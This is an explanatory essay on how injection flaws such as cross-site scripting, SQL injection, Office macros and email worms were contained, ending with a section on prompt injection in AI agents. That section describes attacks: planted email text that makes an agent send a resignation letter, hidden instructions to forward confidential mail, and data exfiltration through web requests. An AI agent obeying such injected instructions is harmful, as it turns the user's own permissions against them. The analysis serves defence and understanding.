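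Early versions used the same escaping everywhere, so they protected paragraphs better than link addresses or scripts. More advanced templates escape by context. The software first reads the template without any outside text and works out whether each gap falls in a paragraph, an address or a script. It then applies the right escaping to the text that fills each gap. This is the closest a web page comes to a parameterised query, because the structure is fixed before the visitor's text is added.

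Programmers can turn off automatic escaping, because sites sometimes need to insert finished markup, such as an article from an editing program. They can also turn it off for text they wrongly believe is safe. The templates don't escape text in old pages that don't use them, or text that scripts insert after the page has reached the browser.

Google prevented most of its programmers from turning off escaping, an approach that Christoph Kern, a security engineer there, described in 2014. Google's page-building code accepts finished markup only in a special data type, and only a small body of code that security specialists have reviewed can create values of that type. If a programmer passes ordinary text, the framework escapes it. If the programmer tries to label the text as safe markup without using the reviewed code, the program does not compile. Kern reported a large drop in cross-site scripting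 bugs in the Google applications that had adopted this approach.

That result shows that programmers can build large, complicated web applications with almost no cross-site scripting flaws. But Google controlled the whole system, so it could decide which frameworks its staff used, rewrite old code and pay specialists to review the exceptions. A shop whose site is assembled from 20 add-ons by different people can't do any of those things.

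### Cookies that scripts cannot read

When someone signs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser sends back with every request so that the site recognises the visitor. An attacker who copies the cookie can often use the account from another computer. In 2002 Microsoft added an option to Internet Explorer that let a site stop scripts on the page from reading a cookie, while the browser still sent it to the site. Other browsers later added the same option.

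Making cookies unreadable to scripts protects one of the most valuable things an attacker's script could take, but it doesn't keep the script out of the page. The script can still act while the victim has the page open, because the browser attaches the cookie to any request the script makes to that site. Samy needed only that ability, so unreadable cookies would not have stopped it.

### Content Security Policy

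Content Security Policy lets a site tell the browser which scripts to run. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began leading work on the standard in 2009. Firefox and Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome, had experimental versions in 2011. The site sends its policy with the page. In the original design, the policy lists the servers that scripts may come from, and the browser blocks scripts from any others. It also blocks scripts written directly into the page, which is where an injected comment would put one. A policy can also restrict where a page sends data, and designers now apply this idea to agents.

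The defence takes effect after another one has failed. If a programmer forgets to escape a comment, the attacker's script reaches the browser but does not run.

Most sites had their own scripts written directly into their pages, so owners had to either move that code into separate files or add an exception to the policy that permitted scripts in the page. The exception also let the attacker's scripts run.

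Weichselbaum and colleagues, all at Google, measured how often this happened. They searched an index of about 106 billion pages on a billion hostnames and found policies on roughly 1.7 million of those hostnames. Many sites used identical policies, so only 26,011 were distinct. The researchers then checked automatically whether an attacker who could already inject markup could still run a script.

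| Distinct policies | Number | Attacker could get past |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Enforced and able to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Of those, free of obvious mistakes | 2,437 | 51.05% |

In the second group, 88 percent of the policies contained the exception for scripts in the page. The owners whose policies failed in the last group had avoided that exception, but most of them had allowed a server that also hosted something an attacker could misuse, such as a data service that returns its answer as a script and lets the requester choose part of that script. Of the 15 servers that policies most often listed, 14 had such a problem, although two of those mattered only if the policy also had another common exception. The people running these services had no reason to see a fault, because the services were harmless until another site relied on them for protection.

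The 94.72 percent is the share of policies that failed, not the share of sites an attacker could break into, because a site with a useless policy may have no injection flaw. The researchers had an interest in the result, since they were proposing a replacement. But they tested only for bypasses that a program could find, so the true failure rate was probably higher, and several of the unsafe servers belonged to their own employer. Counted by hostname, 99.34 percent of policies gave no protection against cross-site scripting, which left about 11,000 hostnames out of a billion with a policy that might have helped.

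Their replacement, now known as a strict policy, approves individual scripts instead of servers. Each time the site sends a page, it generates a new random value, puts it in the policy and attaches it to each of its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the matching value, which an attacker who writes a comment in advance cannot know. The researchers added a rule that lets an approved script load others, so that advertising and statistics code keeps working without a list of approved servers.

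Google had tried both designs on a version of Google Maps with 4 million monthly users. In 2015 its engineers made five major changes to the list of permitted sources to keep the application running. The list grew to 15 long entries and still included an unsafe service. They then switched to a strict policy, which had needed no changes by the time the paper appeared. Google also introduced strict policies on Google Photos and several other services with little effort. The researchers reviewed hundreds of past bugs at Google and expected strict policies to block a large majority of them, but not injections inside a script the site has already approved.

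Strict policies made the defence workable for companies like Google but did not bring it to most of the web. Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 highly ranked domains over several years and documented their operators' long struggle to restrict content this way. They also found that attackers could get around apparently secure lists by registering expired or misspelt domain names that the lists contained. A decade after the Google study, Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) concluded that too few sites had adopted Content Security Policy for it to protect the web's many smaller sites, because it required major changes to existing code and continuous review by experts.

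### Trusted Types

As sites did more of their work in the browser, the flaw appeared there too. A script on the page might take text from the page's URL and write it into the page as markup. The server's templates never handle that text, so they cannot escape it. A strict content security policy may not help either, because the site has approved the script that writes the text.

Trusted Types brings Google's internal method into the browser. JavaScript has a few dozen functions that turn text into markup or code. When a site switches on Trusted Types, those functions no longer accept ordinary text, only values that have passed through a checking routine the site has defined. web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026) describes this as moving the security check from manual review to "a platform-enforced guarantee". Reviewers can concentrate on the checking routines instead of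 reading every line that changes the page. The guarantee still depends on those routines, and a hurried programmer can write one that lets everything through.

Google proposed the feature in 2019, and Chrome and Edge have supported it since May 2020, according to URIports' *Beyond script-src* (2026). Safari followed in September 2025 and Firefox in February 2026, so every major browser now has it. Wang (2025) announced in *Intent to ship* that Firefox would turn it on by default, but it still protects only the sites that enable it.

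The same version of Firefox was the first browser with a standard built-in sanitiser. A developer replaces the usual command for inserting markup with a new one, and the browser removes anything that could run code. In Mozilla's example, the browser keeps a heading but removes an image with a script attached. Because the browser does the filtering, this avoids the mismatch between filter and browser that Samy exploited. The old command still works as before, so the developer has to make the change.

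### How common the flaw still is

In September 2024, six months after their alert on SQL injection, the US agencies CISA and the FBI addressed software makers directly in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability to Compromise Systems* (2024). They wrote that effective solutions had existed for over twenty years and that cross-site scripting flaws "should not be present in software products". They warned that sanitising input does not always work and recommended modern frameworks that separate users' text from the application's code. As in the earlier alert, they asked executives to order reviews but set no penalty for refusing.

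Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) counts more than 970 cases of cross-site scripting in the company's products and services between January 2024 and mid-2025. In the year to July 2025, Microsoft gave 265 cases one of its top two severity ratings, 15 percent of all its cases at that level. It paid researchers $912,300 for reporting cross-site scripting over the same period. Some of the flaws were in new applications built with the latest frameworks. Researchers typically got past sanitisers, found flaws in scripts that change the page in the browser, or exploited unusual behaviour in the frameworks.

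Language models give sites another source of text to escape. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that model features can amplify old web flaws such as cross-site scripting. A site that escapes its visitors' comments may still insert a model's summary of them into the page as unescaped HTML.

Cross-site scripting ranks first in MITRE's Top 25 for 2025, as it did in 2024. The number of records behind that ranking rose by more than 3,000 in a year. GCVE's *CWE-79* lists 68,700 recorded cases, over twice GCVE's total for SQL injection. Like the SQL injection figures, these count reports about products, so they don't show what share of sites have the flaw.

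Attackers appear to use cross-site scripting much less than researchers report it. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) ranks it tenth, applying the same scoring to 182 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE suggests that attackers prefer flaws that let them run code on the target system, and that some kinds of attack are harder to detect. Zorz reports from CISA's 2026 review that most break-ins came from criminals scanning the internet for known flaws. Cross-site scripting suits that method poorly because the attacker has to wait for a victim to open the page. SecurityBrief's coverage of the same review suggests that the flaw may get too much attention compared with those that give attackers control of whole systems. That is a reasonable view for a company deciding what to patch first, but stolen accounts and altered pages can still do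 serious harm to a site's users.

### Whether the flaw is contained

| Milestone | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|
| First public description | February 2000, although discussion boards already guarded against one form |
| First mass harm | October 2005, on MySpace |
| Structural fix available | Escaping by 2000; templates that escape by context from about 2010; Trusted Types from 2020 |
| Fix on by default in the main products | About 2008 to 2013 in the main frameworks; never in browsers |
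| Measured decline | At Google, by 2014; none established for the web as a whole |

By this measure, nobody has contained cross-site scripting, more than 26 years after the advisory. New pages built with mainstream frameworks are much safer than pages built in 2005, but the last row lacks the evidence available for macros and email worms. Microsoft's figures don't provide it, because they cover different ranges of products. Cross-site scripting was the most commonly reported flaw in its online services in 2008 and made up 15 percent of its serious cases in 2025, but the later figure covers a much wider range.

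Browser makers could change the fourth row by enforcing Trusted Types on every site. Scripts that still pass ordinary text to the restricted functions would then stop working, including many on old sites that nobody maintains. Microsoft could give customers better instructions when they complained about the macro block, but instructions wouldn't help browser makers repair millions of abandoned pages, because those pages have no maintainers to follow them.

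## How long containment took and what forced it

Office macros took the longest to get a safe default but are now contained, while SQL injection and cross-site scripting got safe defaults much sooner and are still not contained. The table gives the five milestones for each case. Its email column covers only worms that mail themselves.

| Milestone | Office macros | Email worms | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
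|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public description | 1989 | 1987 | 1998 | 2000 |
| First mass harm | 1995 | 1999 | 2008 | 2005 |
| Structural fix available | 2016 | 2000 | 1992 | 2000, by hand |
| Fix on by default in the main products | 2022 | 2001 | About 2005, in frameworks | About 2008, in frameworks |
| Measured decline | 2021 to 2023 | 2004 to 2007 | Weak, no firm date | None for the web as a whole |

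Subtracting one year from another gives these intervals, each of which could be off by a year.

| Interval in years | Office macros | Email worms | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description to default | 33 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Mass harm to default | 27 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Available fix to default | 6 | 1 | 13 | 8 |
| Description to containment | 34 | 20 | Open after 28 | Open after 26 |
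| Mass harm to containment | 28 | 8 | Open after 18 | Open after 21 |

Email worms took longer to get a safe default than SQL injection or cross-site scripting, counting from when each was first described. Counting from the first mass harm, they took less time than cross-site scripting, because Microsoft did little about a danger known since 1987 until Melissa, and then changed the default in about two years. The figure for SQL injection is negative on this second measure because the safe default came first. The Django framework was writing safe queries in 2005, before criminals began altering hundreds of thousands of web pages.

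Only the ranking of macros as the slowest to be contained is firm, because the order of the others depends on which dates are used. PHP kept its unsafe database functions until 2015. If SQL injection is counted as contained only then, containment took 17 years from its description and 7 from mass harm, longer than for email worms or cross-site scripting by either measure. The 1987 Christmas worm clogged networks around the world, so mass harm from email could reasonably be dated to that year, which would lengthen the time from harm to containment from 2 years to 14.

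SQL injection and cross-site scripting remained poorly contained despite good defaults, because a framework's default protects only the sites that people build or rebuild with it, and old sites keep their old code.

Microsoft announced its Outlook update 11 days after ILOVEYOU and changed the macro default 27 years after Concept. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first figure measures the time to an announcement and the second the time to a new default. F-Secure's *WARNING* (2000), issued on 4 May, already said that the worm might prove worse than Melissa. The finished update became available on 8 June, 35 days later, and nobody had it by default until Outlook 2002 went on sale the following year. By that measure, Microsoft took 2 years to change the default in Outlook and 27 to change it for macros. The difference still needs explaining, because the same company made both products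 and sold them together.

### What could have forced the fixes

Five causes come up repeatedly in the four histories.

| Possible cause | Office macros | Email worms | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that the maker's customers could see | Yes, from 1995 | Yes, from 1999 | Little before 2008 | On one site in 2005 |
| One company controlled the default | Yes | Yes, in Outlook | No | No |
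| Cheap substitute for the risky feature | Only with exemptions | For most people | Yes, and free | For plain text |
| Buyers pressed for a fix | Some did, others resisted | Some did, others resisted | Little sign | Little sign |
| Law or contract | No sign | Fear of liability | Card rules and late fines | Little sign |

Macros are evidence against the idea that **visible harm** forces containment. They caused most reported virus incidents by the late 1990s, yet Microsoft went on adding warnings and optional settings for two more decades. The kind of harm may matter more than the amount. A worm that fills a company's mail server stops everyone's work at once, and everyone knows which program was involved. A macro that downloads banking malware harms one firm, perhaps weeks later, and the firm may well blame the employee who clicked. Visible harm wasn't always necessary, either. Django's developers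 made queries safe before SQL injection had done much conspicuous damage, because they were writing a new tool and had few existing customers to upset.

Macros also count against control of the default as an explanation for how quickly a flaw was contained, because Microsoft could have changed the setting at any time in those 27 years. Control does seem to affect whether a flaw is contained at all. For macros and email attachments, which were contained, one company could change most of the vulnerable copies, while no company could do that for SQL injection or cross-site scripting. The pattern is loose, because Mydoom carried its own mail software and filters run by mail providers also helped stop worms.

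**A ready substitute made containment easier.** Most Outlook users rarely needed to receive a program by email, and when they did, the sender could put it in a ZIP file. A finance department with years of work in its macros had no comparable substitute, and it could tolerate the 2022 macro block mainly because Office exempted trusted folders and signed macros. SQL injection was slow to contain even though parameterised queries were free and did the same job as joined text. Thirteen years passed between Microsoft's ODBC interface and Django. Programmers who saw nothing wrong with their code had no reason to look for a replacement.

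**Pressure from buyers** pushed in both directions, and macros are again the counterexample. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office won't disable VBA macros by default after all* (2022) reported the July withdrawal as a decision to drop the block. Microsoft attributed the withdrawal to feedback. Microsoft (2000) said customers and partners had built thousands of custom tools on Outlook, any of which could have led to complaints about the worm fix. Bekker noted that people even got a warning when they emailed a PowerPoint presentation, because each one contained a script file. Customers tend to complain about a fix even when it leaves most of them better off, because they notice a lost feature right away but never find out that they were spared an infection.

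SQL injection faced the most legal and contractual pressure, from payment-card rules to Heartland's settlements, yet it remains uncontained. In Outlook's case, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft thought fear of liability was a factor, but there is no sign that a court or regulator had ordered anything.

A fast fix may require both conspicuous harm and a single company that can change the default, but the two together don't guarantee one. Outlook had both and was fixed quickly, while macros had both from 1995 and took 27 years. It is harder to say whether both are necessary, because Outlook is the only one of the four cases where a maker quickly changed a product that people already relied on. Frameworks had neither condition and still got safe defaults within a decade of the first description of the attacks, but only for new code.

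Containment probably also required a fix that disrupted customers less than the harm they could see. In the weeks after ILOVEYOU, many customers thought the protection was worth losing some attachments. Blocking macros became less disruptive once Office could block them in files from the internet and leave most in-house files alone. But administrators could do that from 2016, so disruption does not explain the last six years of the delay. Microsoft may have feared complaints, which it did get in 2022.

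This rule deserves limited confidence, because anyone can make a rule fit four cases by adding a condition after seeing an exception. Five causes that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. The cases are also not independent, because the Melissa virus is part of both the macro and email attachment histories, the same company made the main product in both, and the same frameworks addressed both SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

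The sample is also biased, because these four flaws are famous for the damage they did before anyone contained them. Flaws that engineers removed in an early version, or that one maker fixed quietly, left no history for people to retell. The sample therefore probably makes containment look slower than usual and makes a disaster look more necessary for containment than it is. A fairer test would use a list of injection flaws compiled without regard to how they turned out, such as the injection entries in MITRE's catalogue, and date the same milestones for each.

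### Why makers wait

A more general explanation is economic. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His talk on these ideas is sometimes credited with founding the field of security economics, though he says in *Security Economics* that the story is more complex.

Anderson's 2001 paper begins by comparing how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money where it worked. Anderson concluded that trouble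 is likely when the party who could protect a system is not the one who loses if it fails.

Software makers have a further reason to neglect security. Each new user makes a popular program more useful to the others, the first copy costs a lot to produce while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so entering early is very valuable. Anderson called it perfectly rational to ship a product on Tuesday and get it right by version 3. A company trying to dominate also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder, which fits Outlook's openness to other programs.

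Buyers can't easily correct this, because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of either will pay the average:

(3,000 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = $2,000

Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000. A maker who spends more on security is like the owner of the good car. The Virus Bulletin reader who expected thorough scanning to lose customers was describing a similar market.

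Users also have weak incentives. Anderson thought people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers being used against someone else. Much of the damage from a mail worm fell on the people in the victim's address book and on whoever ran their mail servers.

Incentives explain SQL injection less well, because many programmers who joined text into queries didn't know about the flaw and so weren't trading safety for an early launch. Incentives better explain why the habit persisted, since nobody with the power to change it had much reason to. Google's success against cross-site scripting also fits this explanation, since Google wrote the code, ran the sites and suffered when they failed.

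One calculation in the paper shows why fixing flaws one at a time favours attackers. Suppose a product has a million bugs, and each would take a billion hours of testing, on average, to turn up. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one:

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1

A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000 bugs. That is 1 percent of the total, so there is only about a 1 in 100 chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which looks like a slip, and the corrected figures strengthen the argument. One solution Anderson suggests is a single change that removes a large class of bugs. Parameterised queries and automatic escaping do this for the code that uses them.

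### The memo of January 2002

On this view, a dominant maker should change course when insecurity starts to threaten its sales. Something like that happened at Microsoft in 2001, when two worms, Code Red and Nimda, attacked its products. In recollections that Microsoft published 20 years later, the security engineer Michael Howard says the worms led some customers to rethink using the company's web server software. In December 2001, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder and chairman.

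On 15 January 2002, Gates emailed every employee a memo titled "Trustworthy computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates wrote that Microsoft had won customers by adding features, but that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". He gave the change to Outlook as an example of making that choice. He also called for products to be secure as delivered and for fixes to reach customers automatically.

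Outlook was an odd model, because Microsoft had resisted such limits until ILOVEYOU. The Register scoffed that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get a simple change. It unfairly described that change as stopping programs from launching automatically, because attached programs generally ran only when someone opened them.

*Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (Bekker, 2002) cited a New York Times report that Microsoft would stop developing new Windows software for all of February and send 7,000 programmers to security training. The pause lasted nearly twice the planned 30 days. According to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, more than 8,500 engineers put aside their normal work to examine Windows code, at a cost of over $100 million, or roughly $12,000 per engineer.

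About six months after the memo, Gates told customers that email virus incidents had "dropped dramatically" and that a recent virus, Frethem, was reaching only computers without the latest updates. Any improvement did not last, because the share of email that MessageLabs found to be infected rose steeply to its peak in 2004. Unpatched computers could account for some of that rise, but a fix that so many people had not installed was not yet containing email viruses.

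Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, found analysts sceptical of the memo and users more favourable. Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC said Microsoft habitually patched each program instead of reconsidering the design that let attackers in, and wondered why it was only now hearing complaints that users had been making loudly for a long time. John Selph, a network manager at an Arkansas university, had some sympathy for the company. He wrote that customers had demanded closely integrated products with many features and then complained "because they got what they asked for".

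The most useful criticism, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), set out a list of tests for Microsoft. It called on the company to separate data from code throughout its products, store macros separately from Office documents, and stop running scripts in email, at least by default. It also recommended that new installations include as few features as possible, because users often don't know which ones are switched on.

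Office documents can still contain macros, and the macro default changed only 20 years after the memo. An order from the company's leadership to put security first was evidently not enough to quickly change a feature that customers used every day.

The critics also wanted Microsoft to drop its plans for automatic updates over the internet until it could deliver them securely and reliably. That condition was sensible in 2002, but the request has held up less well than their others because waiting also had risks. The Outlook fix reached only people who downloaded it, while the 2022 macro block reached subscribers through their ordinary updates.

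### Where liability stands

Anderson's diagnosis suggests making the party who can fix a flaw pay for the damage. In line with that idea, the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy sought to shift liability to the developers of insecure software. The strategy of 6 March 2026 departs from that approach and promises lighter regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026). It mentions liability, but as part of reducing the burden on companies. The Trump administration had already reversed an initiative to impose stricter security requirements on the government's software suppliers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

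The European Union has taken the opposite approach, with two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply from December 2027, but the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers file reports through a single online platform, which was live three days later, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

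*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the reporting deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning this. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. Organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

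These reports could eventually provide the missing measurements of real SQL injection and cross-site scripting attacks. But they go to national response teams and ENISA, not the public, and they cover only products placed on the market. The flaw in MOVEit would clearly have qualified, but a flaw in code that a shop commissioned for its own website probably would not have. The vulnerability rule might not have covered macro attacks either, since they used a feature that was working as designed.

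The other law, a new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that it now covers AI and other software. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, while twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress.

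Germany was among the twelve. Its parliament passed the law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that German consumers will be able to claim for lost data.

A court can also help claimants by presuming that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. In most countries a maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. This would be hard to prove for SQL injection, which has been described in print since 1998.

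## Prompt injection in agents and why deployers accept it

The makers of AI agents would struggle to argue in court that prompt injection was unknown when their products went on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each described the flaw in their publications, and Anthropic did so on the same page that announced a wider release. They released the agents anyway, and many companies have since connected agents to their email, files and code.

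### One run of an agent

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) shows how an attack on the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can unfold when a user asks it to write an out-of-office reply. An agent connected to a mailbox would handle this task roughly as follows.

1. The agent's software starts a text with the maker's instructions. They describe the agent's job, set some rules and list the available tools, such as searching the mailbox, reading a message and sending one.
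2. The software adds the user's request.
3. The model continues the text with a tool call, a short passage in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details it needs. Here it asks for the user's recent messages.
4. An ordinary program carries out the call and adds the result, including the full text of the emails, to the end of the same text.
5. The model processes the whole text again and writes another tool call, which the program also carries out. This continues until the task is finished.

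A stranger's words enter the model's input when the program adds the emails. The model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. Model makers insert markers to separate their own instructions from the user's request and the results of tools, and they train the model to give outside material less authority. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to follow them. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its markers to identify who wrote it, according to Willison's running log, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*.

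In OpenAI's example, an attacker emails the user a message with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent reads the message while working on an out-of-office reply for the user, and sends the letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI found this attack in testing, using a model it had trained to attack its own agent. A mail server would have had no reason to block the letter, because it came from the user's account through a program with permission to send. The agent is a confused deputy because it used the user's permission to carry out the attacker's instructions.

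Unlike a database that receives a parameterised query, an agent often can't settle its actions in advance, because they depend on the email's contents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a user who asks an agent to draft replies to any meeting requests in the inbox. One message looks like a supplier's enquiry but contains instructions, in white text the user can't see, to forward emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The agent could forward those emails and then draft the replies, and the user might notice nothing wrong.

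### How the flaw got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was told to translate a sentence but followed the instruction in the sentence instead. This happened even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed, the same way programmers had built unsafe database queries.

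Willison hoped for the same remedy, a way to send the model its instructions and its data separately. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took the two as separate inputs and still followed instructions in the data. In April 2023 Willison added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) had already written in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

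The first victims suffered mostly embarrassment. That same week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to post a threat against the president. The bot could write posts but had no access to email or files.

Kai Greshake and colleagues described the more dangerous, indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot with text placed in a web page. Using a mock-up of an email assistant, they also showed that an injected message could make it read the user's address book and forward the message to the user's contacts, much as the Melissa virus had spread in 1999.

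Many people use the term "prompt injection" for jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its maker's rules. Willison thinks developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection, because they don't consider it their problem if a model embarrasses the company that made it.

### The lethal trifecta

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the tools connected to the model. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

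- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have supplied
- a way to send data out

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instructions, private data the agent can access, and a way to receive that data. Removing any one of these stops the theft.

A useful office agent's job tends to require access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Email alone can supply all three, because anyone who knows the address can put text into a mailbox, most of its contents are private, and people want an assistant that can send their replies. Removing the agent's ability to send email may not stop leaks. An agent that opens web pages can include stolen data in the address it requests, and displaying an image from another site can leak data in the same way.

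Users can also assemble the combination by accident. Many agents accept tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to other software. Someone might install one tool that reads the company's files and another that browses the web, from two unrelated makers. Willison notes that makers promptly fixed almost all the cases researchers reported in their products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but that they can't fix combinations users put together themselves.

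The trifecta is a test only for data theft, and an agent can do other damage without meeting all three conditions. The resignation letter, for example, contained no private data and didn't need to leave the company.

### What the makers have said

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with few details about its defences, which was Willison's biggest complaint about the launch. Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, soon answered in a post, which Willison (2025) reproduced in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey called prompt injection an "emerging risk" and said that an attacker might try to get the agent to leak private email or passwords. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that the problem, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It promised to keep searching for new attacks and training its models against them.

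OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check what it asks them to confirm, and avoid broad requests such as letting it handle their whole inbox as it sees fit. The advice is sensible, but handing over the inbox is one of the main reasons to want an agent. Since June 2026 OpenAI has offered an optional Lockdown Mode that restricts how data can leave, which Stuckey said was "not meant for everyone" because it reduces usefulness.

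In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection and that even a 1 percent success rate for attackers was a "meaningful risk". On the same page, it announced that its browser extension was moving from a research preview to a beta version open to everyone on its Max plan. A 1 percent success rate can matter a lot when an attack is easy to repeat, since an attacker who reached 100,000 agents would gain control of 1,000 of them. Anthropic measured its rate against a persistent attacker who combined known techniques, so a crude mass mailing would probably succeed less often.

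In Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to all browsers with agents, and says that the model planning the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" to it. Google added checks around that model, including a second model that reviews each proposed action without seeing the web page. Google first shipped a simpler version of one planned restriction because it did not yet know how the full version would interfere with users' tasks.

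Google released Antigravity, its programming tool, with flaws that let attackers use prompt injection to steal data and run their own code. It listed both as known issues that it was working to fix, so researchers could not claim a reward for reporting them, according to Willison's log.

Microsoft was more careful with Windows. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that malicious content in a document can override an agent's instructions and lead it to send out data or install malware. Microsoft left the feature off by default and let only administrators turn it on, which enables it for every user of the computer. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes Microsoft's advice to enable it only "if you understand the security implications". Agents could then request access to six folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads, where many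 people keep nearly all their files. The default is safer than the one macros had in the 1990s, but administrators who change it have only a warning to help them judge the risk.

Some makers have since become more confident. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in most plans for Claude Code, its programming agent, so that a separate model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison reported that none of 720 attempts succeeded in a test Anthropic had commissioned, but he wanted more independent confirmation. Wu's claim doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's remark about scams, since a company can stop all the attacks it knows about without having a fix for the ones it doesn't.

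### Who has connected agents to what

Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 1,253 security professionals about which of their organisations' systems AI tools could both read and change.

| System | Organisations giving AI write access |
|---|---|
| Productivity and collaboration tools | 53% |
| Email | 40% |
| Customer data platforms | 27% |
| Code repositories | 25% |
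| Cloud infrastructure | 13% |
| Systems that control staff logins | 8% |
| None, reading only | 29% |

An agent with read-only access to a mailbox may still leak its contents if it can also browse the web, so the last row includes some organisations with the full trifecta. Only 9 percent of respondents said they could reliably stop a risky action before an agent completed it, and another 24 percent said they could stop some.

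Other surveys also report that agents are widespread. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 43 percent of organisations said more than half their employees used agents regularly. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) covers a survey in which 71 percent of organisations used AI tools that reach core business systems. Much of this research comes from companies that sell protection for agents and benefit if agents look common and dangerous, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. Zenity, one such company, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions.

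Buyers seem to know about the risks. In Okta's *Survey* of decision-makers, 83 percent named data leakage as a concern about agents and 80 percent named excessive access. But the people who approve a deployment may be more optimistic about it than those who run it. ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* reports that 65 percent of top executives, but only 35 percent of staff, said their organisation had tools or processes for responding to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injection.

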